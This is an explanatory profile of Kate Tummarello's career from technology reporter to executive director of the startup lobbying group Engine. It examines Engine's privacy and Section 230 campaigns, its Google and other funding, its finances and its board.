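# Kate Tummarello: from technology policy reporter to executive director of Engine

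## Who is Kate Tummarello, and how did she come to lead Engine?

Kate Tummarello is the executive director of Engine, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that lobbies and does research on behalf of technology startups. She reported on technology policy in Washington for some years, then worked on surveillance reform at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco. People who follow the debates over AI law may come across her name because Engine represents small companies in those debates and has published what it calls a "pro-startup policy agenda on AI."

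### What Engine is

Engine is legally two organizations. Engine Advocacy, the lobbying arm, is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofit, which can lobby without a fixed limit and does not have to name its donors publicly. Engine Foundation, the research and education arm, is a 501(c)(3) charity. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from their taxes, and in return the law limits how much it can lobby. Reports from before 2018 refer to an earlier body, the Engine Research Foundation.

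Both arms use the name "Engine" in public. Engine's announcement of Tummarello's appointment ends with a note headed "About Engine Advocacy." Engine's *KIP Summer 2026*, an advertisement for a policy fellow, uses the name Engine Foundation and then shortens it to "Engine." The advertisement also indicates the range of Engine's work, which includes skilled immigration and science education, taxes and investment, international trade, data privacy and security, and the legal protection of online services that carry other people's material.

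Engine began with that last subject in 2011, when Congress was considering two anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Google was among Engine's early backers. The bills targeted foreign websites that dealt in pirated films and music or in counterfeit goods. Since US courts could not easily reach those sites, the bills put the burden on American companies. Under a court order, a search engine would have to drop its links to a site, and payment firms and advertising networks would have to stop doing business with it. Film studios and record labels saw this as the only practical way to act against pirates abroad. Internet companies answered that the bills would make them police the web and would expose lawful sites to blocking. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest,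 and within days the leaders of both chambers shelved the bills.

### Reporting on technology policy

Tummarello studied public policy at Hamilton College, according to SXSW's *Kate Tummarello*, a 2022 speaker biography. She reported for Communications Daily, a trade newsletter on telecommunications regulation, then for The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, and then for Politico. Common Dreams' *Kate Tummarello*, an author page from her time at EFF, lists her subjects as privacy, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic), internet governance and intellectual property.

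Two stories from The Hill in January 2014 give some idea of what Tummarello covered. The first reported that Snapchat, then a young disappearing-photo app company, had hired Washington lobbyists for the first time. LobbyComply Blog's *Tuesday Lobbying and Campaign Finance News Update* (2014) lists it under her byline on January 7. According to NBC San Diego's *Snapchat Hires Lobbyists*, the news came from a lobbying disclosure dated January 1. Snapchat had hired the firm Heather Podesta + Partners to work on communications, computer and consumer protection issues and to explain to policymakers how the app worked. Hackers had just exposed the information of millions of Snapchat users, and some critics wanted the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Startups that first turn to Washington after something has gone wrong are common in Engine's line of work, though Tummarello was then covering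 such companies for a newspaper.

The second story, from January 28, was headlined "Privacy, radio royalty fees on Nadler's radar." She wrote it with Julian Hattem, and State of the Net, an annual internet policy conference in Washington, included it in a list of press coverage. Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, sat on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles both copyright and much surveillance law. The committee had long argued over radio royalties, because American broadcast stations pay songwriters but not performers when they air a record. Hattem had two other stories in The Hill that day, both about Senator Rand Paul and government surveillance. Edward Snowden had disclosed the National Security Agency's (NSA) programs less than a year earlier, and the subject was hard for technology reporters in Washington to avoid.

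Her articles for Communications Daily and Politico are harder to trace, since both outlets sell much of their policy coverage to subscribers only.

In a profile for TheBridge, a networking community for people in technology and politics, Tummarello said the skill from an earlier job that helped her most was writing "clearly, compellingly, and quickly." She said journalism drills this into you, and that she used it at Engine for emails, op-eds, testimony and one-page briefings. She named noticing that you don't understand something and asking the right questions as the most underrated virtue in an employee. Beat reporters rely on the same ability. She did not discuss why she gave up reporting.

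### Surveillance work at the Electronic Frontier Foundation

By January 2017, Tummarello was working on surveillance for EFF's activism team. That month, days before Barack Obama left office, his administration changed the rules for sharing what the NSA collects under Executive Order 12333, a 1981 presidential order that governs much of the agency's spying abroad. Tummarello (2017) explained the change to EFF's readers in *Obama Expands Surveillance Powers on His Way Out*. Previously, the NSA had screened its intercepts and removed unnecessary personal information, including that of innocent people, before passing anything to domestic agencies. Under the new rules, it could give the raw streams to agencies such as the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration.

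The post reads in part like a news story. It openly relies on that day's New York Times report and describes both the reach of the new rules and their limits. Analysts could search the raw data for information about Americans only for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, not for domestic criminal cases. In the full text on EFF's site, Tummarello then objects that an analyst who came across evidence of any crime by an American would send it to the Justice Department. She concludes that domestic law enforcement could use material gathered without a warrant, "raw and unfiltered," to prosecute people who posed no threat to national security.

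Her conclusion is somewhat broader than the rule she had described. The rule did not let investigators search the raw data for ordinary crimes, so prosecutors would receive only what an analyst had come across while looking for something else. Her complaint still holds for a person caught that way, because no court had approved the collection. The post ends with a statement of disappointment in the administration and a request that readers sign a petition, neither of which would appear in a newspaper story.

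She also edited EFFector, the group's email newsletter, which listed her as a policy analyst. A May 2017 issue was devoted to the NSA's decision to stop what it called "about" searches. The article has no byline, so it is safer to read it as EFF's position than as her own writing. According to EFF, the NSA ran a program named Upstream that copied traffic from the high-capacity cables that carry the internet, then searched the copies for identifiers, such as email addresses, that it connected with foreign intelligence targets. A search of the "to" and "from" fields finds messages that a target sent or received. An "about" search also covers the body of the message, so it can pick up an exchange between two people who are not targets just because one of them mentions a target's address.

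The newsletter called the decision a win for privacy but was careful about whom it credited. The NSA had acknowledged "inadvertent compliance incidents," meaning it had broken restrictions imposed by the court that oversees its surveillance. EFF wanted Congress to ban "about" searches by law. It also urged readers to press their representatives to let warrantless Upstream surveillance lapse at the end of 2017, when its legal basis, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, was due to expire. Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 and did not end "about" collection by statute until 2024.

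The next issue, in June, returned to Section 702. Intelligence officials had promised Congress an estimate of how many American communications the program collected, but EFF reported that the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, now refused to provide one, citing national security and privacy. The rest of the issue covered a day of protest in defense of net neutrality, a court ruling against an abusive patent owner, and a brief EFF had filed supporting Twitter's position in a terrorism case. Startups have a stake in all of these, and Engine works in the same policy areas.

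### From policy analyst to executive director

Tummarello moved to Engine in 2017, in June at the earliest, since that month's newsletter still lists her as its editor. She became Engine's policy director in 2019. Engine lists her subjects as privacy, telecommunications and intermediary liability.

Intermediary liability is the question of when an online service is legally responsible for what its users post. If a customer writes a defamatory review, the business it defames can sue the customer, but it may prefer to sue the review site, which is easier to find and probably has more money. Two American court rulings in the 1990s put services that moderated their forums at greater legal risk than those that didn't. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable. In 1995 a New York state court treated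 its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards.

Congress removed that penalty in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. A separate provision protects a service that takes down objectionable material in good faith. Users and services remain liable for what they write themselves. Section 230 does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has not covered certain claims over sex trafficking. Copyright claims fall under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally protects a hosting service only if it removes infringing material once the owner complains.

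In the Twitter case, the plaintiffs wanted to hold the company responsible for material support of terrorism because it had provided accounts to people who discussed and promoted terrorism. EFF's brief argued that Section 230 protects a platform from liability for its users' actions, and that a ruling against Twitter would also infringe the First Amendment rights of the company and its readers. Critics of Section 230 object to this kind of result because it can leave an injured person with no one to sue except an anonymous or penniless user. The debate continues, and when the law turned 30 in February 2026, Engine credited it with "supporting user expression online, despite continued scrutiny."

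Tummarello became executive director during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Engine's announcement is undated, but in it she speaks of "navigating the pandemic," and she already had the title when she told TheBridge she had been doing everything virtually for ten months. If those months began with the closures of March 2020, the profile dates from about January 2021, and she was appointed between those dates.

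Julie Samuels, who had also come to Engine from EFF, was its first leader and later sat on its board. Evan Engstrom succeeded her, and Tummarello, who had worked at Engine for about three years, succeeded him. Samuels spoke for the board in the announcement, crediting Tummarello with "a critical role in developing Engine's priorities" and with knowing both startups and politics. Tummarello said she wanted to continue raising "the voices and policy concerns" of startups across the country.

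That announcement does not mention AI, and her later conference biographies do not list it among her subjects. The 2022 biography gives intermediary liability as an example, and the 2026 one, CES's *Kate Tummarello*, adds privacy, security and access to capital. The CES biography lists her as executive director for a session on abusive lawsuits and what they cost American innovators, held on January 8, 2026, at the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas.

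## How does Engine lobby for startups, and what has Tummarello argued?

Tummarello mainly argues that lawmakers write technology rules with a few very large companies in mind, leaving startups with costs that only those companies can afford. She told TheBridge that policymakers too often look at the industry "as if it's just the biggest companies." In her letter opening Engine's *2023 Annual Report*, she described a willingness to change policy in response to "real and perceived" wrongdoing by some of the largest firms, despite the harm to everyone else. She also discussed content moderation, antitrust and Engine's tactics in a podcast interview at the University of North Carolina, according to the university's summary.

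The letter adds that startups usually have the most "skin in the game" on Engine's issues, and sometimes the only real stake. That goes too far, because people whose data a company sells or whose reputation a post ruins also have a stake.

Tummarello, then Engine's policy director, explained how the costs arise in *Protecting Privacy While Promoting Innovation And Competition*, a June 2020 op-ed for the technology policy site Techdirt (Tummarello, 2020). She pointed out that large companies can build their own analytics and security systems, while startups rely on outside vendors. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a contract between the "controller," which decides how to use personal data, and the "processor," which handles it on the controller's behalf. A startup with dozens of vendors therefore has dozens of contracts to renegotiate.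 She also cited an estimate, commissioned by California's Department of Justice, that complying with the state's own privacy law would cost a small business up to $50,000 and that small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the total cost. This is better evidence than a founder's complaint because California had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of its own law.

### Turning founders into advocates

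Engine had a staff of six at the end of 2023, and it depends on founders to make much of its case. Its contact with a founder often begins with #StartupsEverywhere, a profile series in which founders describe their companies and the obstacles they have faced. In 2023 the series covered 33 companies and support organizations in 19 states. The profiles give founders some publicity and give Engine's staff examples to use and people to call when a bill comes up.

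Engine then arranges for founders to meet lawmakers. Every August it runs Congressional Startup Day, when members of Congress meet startups from their districts or states. It arranged 18 of these meetings in 2023, and local business groups help find the companies. In May 2023 Engine also brought eight founders from four states to Washington for its annual "fly-in," where they spoke on a panel and met their members of Congress, committee staff and leadership staff from both chambers. Founders are constituents and employers, and they can tell legislators how a rule would affect their companies.

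Engine can enlist the same founder repeatedly, as it did in 2023 with Tani Chambers, co-founder of the New York startup RAVN. In February, Engine helped Chambers send a House committee a letter about the definition of an "accredited investor," the test of wealth or expertise that decides who may invest in many private companies. That month it also quoted Chambers on data privacy in a handout for a different committee. RAVN signed Engine's privacy letter in April, and in July Engine worked with Chambers on an op-ed about investment rules.

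Founders know their own costs better than any lobbyist does, but the founders Engine presents may not represent startups as a whole. Engine chooses whom to call and on which subject, and a founder who thinks a privacy law is reasonable has little reason to go to Washington to oppose it. Engine partly acknowledges this problem in its *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025), writing that no one "can credibly speak for all of 'Little Tech,'" but it still pairs its recommendations with quotations from founders in its network.

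### The privacy campaign

The United States has no general federal privacy law for consumer data, and states have written their own. Engine calls these state laws a "patchwork" and wants a federal law that preempts, or overrides, them. Tummarello did not originate this position, as her predecessor, Engstrom (2019), had already taken startups' concerns about privacy law to a Senate subcommittee in *Small Business Perspectives on a Federal Data Privacy Framework*.

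In the 2020 op-ed, Tummarello imagined a two-person startup in North Dakota that has to comply with a different law in every state where it has users. She argued that the startup couldn't just follow the strictest law everywhere, because the laws don't simply build on one another. Some proposals gave people a right to see and delete only data that readily identified them, while others covered any data a company held about them. Under the second kind, a company that had stripped names from its records for safety might have to reattach them to answer a request.

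Many state laws exempt small companies, which qualifies the North Dakota example. In *Startups and State Privacy Laws*, published before California's law took effect, Engine wrote that the law would bind "any company that collects California consumers' data." But the statute originally covered only businesses that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled data from at least 50,000 consumers, households or devices a year, or earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data. Even so, a free app could pass the second threshold with about 137 new Californian devices a day, so the law could reach a company with two employees.

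In 2023 Engine estimated how much the patchwork of state privacy laws costs startups. It previewed the results for a House subcommittee in *Startups need a federal privacy framework that works for them* (2023) and released the full study in March. Individual startups had invested between $100,000 and more than $300,000 in privacy infrastructure and compliance, and each additional state framework cost them another $15,000 to $60,000 or more. For comparison, Engine cited its 2021 research, which found that a venture-backed, seed-stage startup, meaning a young company that has raised some outside money, has an average of $55,000 a month for all its expenses.

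At those rates, five more frameworks would cost $75,000 to $300,000, or about 1.4 to 5.5 months of the average company's resources. This assumes that each framework adds its full cost, which it probably doesn't. Crenshaw (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, counts 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws and notes that most follow a model that Virginia pioneered, with California and Maryland among the stricter exceptions. Once a company can delete a Virginian's data on request, it can reuse most of that work in the next state with a similar law.

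Only five states had such laws when Engine published its study. If each of the 15 laws passed since then had added $15,000 to $60,000 in costs, a startup subject to all of them would have spent another $225,000 to $900,000. The higher sum is more than 16 months of the average seed-stage company's resources, and few startups probably paid it. Engine still repeated the 2023 figures in *The newest attempt at a federal privacy framework*, after 20 states had such laws.

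The study's method also limits what the figures can show. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *State Data Privacy Laws*, a University of Michigan student worked with Engine from September 2022 to February 2023 and interviewed people at startups about legal, operational and technology costs. Neither the school's description nor Engine's summary for Congress includes the number of interviewees or how the student chose them. At least one founder quoted in the summary, Andrew Prystai of Event Vesta in Omaha, already had ties to Engine, which had profiled him in 2021.

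Interviews are a good way to learn which tasks cost money and why. Camila Lopez of People Clerk, for instance, told Engine that her company's lawyers kept warning that the rules were still changing, which made it hard to keep a privacy policy up to date. But interviews with an unstated number of founders cannot establish what a typical startup pays. The larger figure also includes costs that a startup would still have under a single federal law, such as security measures and a way to answer customers' requests. The cost of each added state is more relevant to the case for preemption.

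In April, Engine (2023) and 65 other signatories made a stronger claim in a letter to the leaders of two congressional committees. Citing the new research, they wrote that "we each spend hundreds of thousands" of dollars and as much as 20 percent of revenue on compliance work that is often duplicative. The signatories included an angel investor group and other support organizations, so a study of startups' costs could hardly show that every signatory spent this much. They asked Congress to preempt state laws, limit bad-faith lawsuits, and take account of startups' small budgets and reliance on outside tools. In May the founders came to Washington with the same message. *Startups & Data Privacy*, a handout for their visit, called for "exclusively" agency enforcement, which would stop individuals from suing under the law at all.

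Defenders of state laws answer that Congress has debated privacy for years without passing a general law, and that states protect people in the meantime. They also want states to be able to experiment. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. In 2022, California's privacy agency opposed a federal privacy bill in the House because it would have weakened Californians' protections. The attorneys general of California and several other states asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could add to. EFF, Tummarello's former employer, also objected to preemption and wanted a strong right for individuals to sue.

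Supporters of comprehensive privacy laws argue that companies pay most of the cost early and then find compliance easier. The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023) calls that argument optimistic, because companies keep adding features and have to follow laws from outside their own state. States can also protect small companies directly. Under a Vermont bill described in the University of Vermont's *Data Privacy Regulation* (2025), consumers could not sue a company registered in the state with less than $25 million in revenue the previous year. Such an exemption would address much of Engine's concern about lawsuits without overriding any state's law, but the laws would still differ between states.

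In the op-ed, Tummarello accepted that state action "makes sense" when Congress does nothing, and she asked for a federal law that built on the goals of existing efforts. If Congress matched the strongest state protections, consumers would lose little at first, though states could no longer improve on them. In its letter, Engine mostly left open how strong the federal law should be. It mentioned "baseline protections" for customers, but its four specific requests all concerned the burden on companies.

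### Section 230 and Gonzalez v. Google

Tummarello also cites the cost of compliance and lawsuits in defending Section 230, the liability shield for online services. The Supreme Court took up its first major case on the law in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Islamic State attackers had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American, in Paris in November 2015. Her family sued Google for allegedly helping the group spread its propaganda through YouTube, according to MediaPost's *Google Draws Support In Battle At Supreme Court Over Recommendations*. They argued that Google was responsible for what YouTube recommended, even if others had made the videos. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had sided with Google, according to Just Security's *Mapping the Key Arguments in Supreme Court Amicus Briefs*.

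Engine had a part in two briefs supporting Google, both from January 2023, and signed one of them itself. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of M. Chris Riley*, Riley (2023) argued together with Engine and the Copia Institute, a think tank run by Techdirt's publisher, that a site has to put its content in some order and that doing so does not make the site the content's author. They read earlier cases to mean that a service should lose protection only when it helps make the content unlawful. Their example was Roommates.com, a housing site that required users to answer questions about protected characteristics and supplied the possible answers. A court held that the site could be liable for those answers but not for what users wrote in their own words.

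The brief also cites Veoh, a video site that competed with YouTube. Veoh had to defend itself against a copyright claim, where Section 230 offered no protection. Veoh won, but the cost of the case had already driven it into bankruptcy. This is strong evidence that a lawsuit can ruin a small company that has done nothing illegal, though it doesn't show how often that would happen if the Court narrowed Section 230.

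The other brief came from 18 internet creators and the Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to reach a wide public. Engine did not sign it, but its Digital Entrepreneur Project helped organize it. The Authors Alliance (2023) and the creators disclosed that the project also helped pay for it. The creators and the Alliance argued that recommendations let people without a publisher or studio find an audience. In *Creators defend key Internet law to the Supreme Court*, Engine quotes Jordan Maron, who makes gaming videos, saying that about half his views came from accounts that didn't subscribe to him. Maron had 11.4 million subscribers on one channel and thought he would "probably turn out fine" if the rules changed, but he worried about people just starting out. Most of the other creators also had large followings, so the brief presents people for whom recommendations had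 worked very well.

Tummarello contributed a short statement, which Engine published with the filings. She said that every startup that hosts user content and every creator who builds an audience online needs Section 230.

On the other side, the federal government told the Court that Section 230 protects a platform for hosting a video but does not automatically protect its choice to recommend it. Critics outside the case have gone further. Franks (2024), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, described the law as a "Good Samaritan" measure meant to encourage voluntary, good-faith efforts to help others. She and other critics object that courts have extended it to companies that make no such effort. Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, argued that the law should be repealed because its protections harm children and democracy.

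In May 2023 the Court issued a three-page opinion that did not address Section 230, as Covington's *The US Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) explains. The same day, in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices rejected nearly identical claims under anti-terrorism law, so most of the family's case would fail however the Court read Section 230. The outcome left in place the protection Engine wanted, but the Court did not adopt the reasoning in either brief.

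A year later, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 after about 18 months. In *Testimony of Kate Tummarello*, Tummarello (2024) told a subcommittee that the law is only a faster way to reach "an inevitable legal conclusion" that courts shouldn't punish a platform for user conduct it couldn't be expected to know about. Her example was a startup that lets people review the accessibility of public places. If a wheelchair user writes that a restaurant has no accessible restroom, the restaurant can threaten to sue. Even if the startup wins, she said, defending the case costs tens of thousands of dollars with Section 230 and hundreds of thousands without it. A company with $55,000 a month would usually do better to delete the review.

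Her point about cost is persuasive, but the legal outcome is less certain than she suggested. Before Section 230, a bookseller or other distributor could be liable for defamation if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was distributing. Since 1997, courts have generally protected online services even after someone has notified them of a defamatory post. Repeal could therefore change who wins some cases as well as how much they cost. A review site might take down honest criticism whenever a business complains, but people who were actually defamed would gain a way to get the posts removed.

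The bill's sponsors expected a deadline to force large technology companies to negotiate, but Tummarello expected it to leave the industry's harshest critics in Congress with no reason to compromise, since the law would expire if they did nothing. Congress did not pass the bill.

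## Who pays for Engine, and how independent is it?

Engine gets almost all its money from donations. Startups can join its network for free, and the donors Engine has named are mostly technology companies and foundations. Google, the defendant in *Gonzalez*, has disclosed giving money to Engine since 2013, but not how much. Critics have therefore asked whether Engine represents startups or Google.

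### The 2018 report and the replies

The most detailed attack is *The Lobbyist in the Garage*, which the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability released in May 2018. It argued that Google had created Engine and used it "to hide behind startups." Tummarello had joined Engine's staff the year before, but Engstrom was still executive director. He replied in The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google*, published the same day, that Engine based its decisions on startups' interests and feedback, "not the positions of our funders." A Google spokesperson said that Google and Engine often agreed but that Engine was independent.

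Campaign for Accountability, which made the accusations, also had a conflict of interest because it received major funding from Oracle, which had been fighting Google in court for eight years over Android. Google complained that the group did not list its corporate donors. An Oracle senior vice president denied that the company had any part in the report and said it had never heard of Engine. That is odd because, according to the report, Engine had filed a brief in Oracle's case against Google. Still, much of the evidence consists of public documents that Oracle's money could not have altered, and Engine mostly disputed what the facts meant.

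The best evidence is from the launch. In November 2011 a Bay Area writer emailed an engineer that Derek Slater, a policy manager at Google, was "starting to pursue" a new advocacy organization called Engine. The email included an invitation to a kickoff party sponsored by Google, with replies going to another Google policy employee. Slater then recruited startups online. Engine responded that Slater had helped it get started but was not a founder and never had a formal role. The writer may have exaggerated Slater's part, but Google's policy staff plainly helped launch Engine. The email does not show who chose Engine's positions.

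A Campaign for Accountability report counted two former Google employees among Engine's three founders, while The Intercept counted three. They seem to have counted different people. The report names Joshua To and Josh Mendelsohn, who had both left Google by 2010, and elsewhere calls Mike McGeary, Engine's political strategist, a co-founder. The Intercept names Luis Arbulu, another former Google employee, as the third founder.

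The founders also ran a startup incubator, Hattery, which gave Engine office space and paid McGeary's salary. Google bought Hattery in 2013 and hired most of its staff, while the advocacy and communications team joined Engine. Engine said Google had never directly paid any of Engine's employees, which is consistent with this account if Hattery stopped paying McGeary once Google owned it.

Engine and Google had also hired the same lobbying firm, S-3 Group, but this means little because such firms usually have many clients. Peter Pappas, who advised both organizations on patents, is a closer link, as is Marvin Ammori, an Engine director who had called Google his "largest and most established client." Either man could have carried ideas between the two organizations, though the report contains no message in which Google told Engine what to do. Campaign for Accountability also pointed out that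 Ammori and three Google policy employees were among Engine's first 11 Twitter followers. This proves very little, since people who work in policy routinely follow new policy groups.

Engine was useful to Google in the fight over the bill that created Section 230's sex-trafficking exception in 2018. Google opposed the bill but drew heavy criticism for it and stayed in the background. Engstrom testified against the bill, Engine organized letters to Congress, and a Google lobbyist cited Engstrom's statements to congressional staff. Rick Lane, a former 21st Century Fox lobbyist who helped the bill's supporters, told The Intercept that warning of harm to Google and Amazon wouldn't get anyone far, but warning of harm to startups could. The episode explains why Google would want to pay for Engine, even if Engine sincerely believed its arguments, but it doesn't show that Google directed Engine.

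Engine's main evidence of independence was its position in the 2014 net neutrality debate. It wanted the Federal Communications Commission to reclassify broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which governs telephone companies. That would give the agency firm legal ground for strict rules. Google was more muted, and its trade group, the Internet Association, declined to endorse reclassification. But Campaign for Accountability listed stronger net neutrality rules among the Google priorities that Engine had fought for. Both accounts can be true if Google favored stronger rules but not reclassification. Engine did break with its funder, but by going further in a direction Google already favored, which takes less independence than opposing something Google wanted.

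Engine named other donors, including Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg, and the Koch and Knight foundations, but would not name them all or say how much each had given. T-Mobile and Sprint sold internet access, so the rules Engine wanted would have applied to them, though The Intercept doesn't report when they gave. Engine also named Yelp, one of Google's loudest critics, but a Yelp executive said the company probably hadn't given money "in a while." The variety of donors makes it less likely that Google controlled Engine, but without the amounts, we can't rule out that Google paid for most of its work.

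### Funders under Tummarello

Google still supports Engine. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists Engine Advocacy among the groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from the company's US policy team, again without giving an amount. In early 2025, Google removed 214 groups from the list and added 101, according to the Tech Transparency Project, which grew out of Campaign for Accountability. Because Google is a leading AI developer, its support is also relevant to Engine's AI work, including the coalition against SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill.

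The same list includes the Center for American Progress, the Federalist Society and the American Civil Liberties Union, which are unlikely to all be following one company's instructions. Google writes on its *Transparency* page, updated in February 2026, that it respects the independence of the groups it supports and doesn't necessarily endorse their whole agendas. It also defends Section 230 there and describes its advocacy for a federal privacy law. These are the subjects of two of Engine's largest campaigns, so Google has had little reason to interfere in them.

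Campaign for Accountability had raised a related problem with court briefs. The rules require a group to disclose money given specifically to fund a brief, but not general support. Engine could therefore side with Google in *Gonzalez* without having to tell the justices about any general donations from Google.

Another donor, Stand Together Trust, has a broader interest. It belongs to a network that the industrialist Charles Koch founded and that generally favors less regulation. According to Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, the trust has supported Engine's "Nuts and Bolts" briefings for congressional staff since 2017. It began supporting Engine's research in 2020, and the following year Engine published its estimate of $55,000 a month for the average seed-stage startup.

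Engine has relied on that number ever since. In the profile, Tummarello says that any unforeseen cost, "like the impact from a new state or federal regulation," puts such a company at risk. A donor that dislikes regulation helped pay for a figure that Engine uses to argue against regulation. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but Engine's audience should know about it.

The Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, a Kansas City charity that promotes entrepreneurship, paid for work that has much less to do with large technology companies. Cause IQ's *Engine Foundation*, a summary of Engine's charity filings, lists a Kauffman grant of $120,000. Engine used a two-year grant to run Innovation for All, a project that held separate roundtables in 2023 for immigrant, LGBTQ+, women and rural founders. The founders described trouble with visas, a shortage of investors and poor broadband. The letter and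 op-ed on accredited investors that Engine prepared with Tani Chambers came out of this project.

In January 2023 Engine published "Tools to Compete" with the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The report covers the free and low-cost services that startups use to build products and find customers. CCIA contributed an analysis of how much these services save, and Engine surveyed its own network and collected founders' stories.

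The savings are surely real, but CCIA's members sell or give away many of these tools and were fighting antitrust bills in Congress at the time. A study of savings helps them argue that their size benefits small businesses. It would not measure what a startup loses when the company that supplies its tools also competes with it.

### Income

Engine's lobbying arm, Engine Advocacy, and its research arm file separate tax returns (Form 990s). The lobbying arm's figures below come from ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy*. The research arm's figures before 2018 come from *Engine Research Foundation* on Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' returns, and most of the later ones also come from Siviq. Engine Foundation replaced Engine Research Foundation in 2018, so the research arm has two figures for that year.

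| Year | Engine Advocacy | Research arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $848,769 | $585,072 |
| 2014 | $1,473,118 | $744,519 |
| 2015 | $1,489,230 | $972,828 |
| 2016 | $717,502 | $397,792 |
| 2017 | $1,599,733 | $586,684 |
| 2018 | $818,605 | $127,118 (old), $738,929 (new) |
| 2019 | $1,253,205 | $975,027 |
| 2020 | $1,159,809 | $1,343,806 |
| 2021 | $1,095,055 | $941,576 |
| 2022 | $1,120,780 | $670,824 |
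| 2023 | $1,376,233 | $618,664 |
| 2024 | $812,360 | $461,755 |

Engine Foundation's figures for 2018 to 2020 are the gifts it listed in its 2022 return. In that return, it also reported $941,576 in total revenue and $832,199 in gifts for 2021, and income of $670,824 for 2022. The 2024 figure is less certain because Siviq has published only summary numbers for that year. If it is right, the foundation's income fell by 31 percent from 2022 to 2024.

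Adding the two columns would count some money twice, because Engine Advocacy passes much of its income to the foundation. According to its 2024 return on Siviq, Engine Advocacy gave the foundation $374,468 that year, about four-fifths of the foundation's income. The arrangement is long-standing. In 2018, Engine Advocacy gave the new foundation $478,054, according to its return on Siviq, and the old foundation gave it another $124,391, according to Siviq. Together these transfers made up about four-fifths of the gifts the new foundation received. Google's list includes only Engine Advocacy, but a company that gives to the lobbying arm in effect also helps pay for the research.

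Excluding the transfers, Engine as a whole took in about $1.3 million in 2022, $1.54 million in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024. Income fell about 41 percent from 2023 to 2024. The public copies of the returns leave out donors' names, so outsiders can't tell whether one large donor left or several gave less. The returns also don't show whether any AI developer besides Google pays Engine.

Campaign for Accountability probably avoided the same kind of double counting when it stated that the two arms raised a combined $4.4 million from 2013 to 2015. The arms reported about $6.1 million in income for those years, and the group mentions in a footnote that $1.8 million of Engine Advocacy's money went to the research foundation. Subtracting that transfer leaves roughly $4.3 million, and the small difference could come from rounding.

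### The board and advisers

In 2024 ProPublica listed five directors of Engine Advocacy: Julie Samuels, Josh Mendelsohn, Derek Parham, Michael Petricone and Hannah Poteat. Mendelsohn and Parham once worked at Google. Engine disclosed in its return that Samuels and Mendelsohn are married. Ammori last appears in the filings for 2019, so the board's ties to Google are weaker than in 2018 and now consist of directors who left the company years ago.

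Petricone is the more current link to large companies. Engine describes him as a senior vice president of the Consumer Technology Association, the trade group that runs the CES show, where Tummarello was due to speak in January 2026. The association has given Engine Foundation $10,000, according to Cause IQ, and Google's 2025 list includes both the association and CCIA. The association also answers to members much larger than startups, though a director from a trade association can still be loyal to startups.

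On its Form 990, Engine Advocacy counts all five directors as independent, which mainly means that they and their families have no significant pay from or business dealings with the nonprofit. The term does not cover ties to donors. Engine Advocacy also reported that it has no members with the power to elect the board. Startups supply Engine's stories and signatures, but they don't choose its directors or have to pay for its work. A founder in the network who thinks Engine has taken the wrong side can complain or leave.

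Engine's site lists 13 advisers on an undated page that may be old. Seven are investors, including Ron Conway and Brad Feld. Another adviser, Mike Masnick, founded Techdirt, which published Tummarello's 2020 op-ed on privacy. Investors share many of a startup's interests, but they usually make their money when someone buys the company or its shares, which matters for Engine's position on mergers.

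### Competition and acquisitions

In 2018 Campaign for Accountability accused Engine of silence on antitrust and on Google's purchases of Waze, a navigation app, and Nest, which made smart thermostats. The Intercept also found nothing about merger policy among Engine's top issues. "Silence" was slightly too strong even then, since Campaign for Accountability itself reported that Engine had opposed a merger between two cable companies, Comcast and Time Warner Cable, and had written about Facebook's purchase of Instagram. Judging by the title of the Instagram post, though, Engine seems to have objected to the Federal Trade Commission's review of the deal, not to the deal itself.

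Under Tummarello, Engine is no longer silent on competition, but it has defended the kind of deal that its critics wanted it to oppose. In 2022 it published a study of acquisitions that combined statistics with founders' accounts. That year Congress was considering a bill that would have made it much harder for the largest platforms to buy potential competitors. In September 2023 Engine added more founders, investors and local support groups to the research, which it summarizes as showing how acquisitions move money and talent through startup communities, especially outside Silicon Valley and New York.

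Founders have good reasons to take that position. Few startups sell shares to the public, so most that succeed pay back their investors by selling the company. Suppose a large platform would pay $50 million for a startup and the next bidder would pay $30 million. If the law bars the platform from buying, the founders and investors lose up to $20 million. Investors who expect lower prices will also put less money into new companies. After a sale, the founders and early employees may use what they earn to start or fund other companies in the same city, which is the benefit Engine emphasizes.

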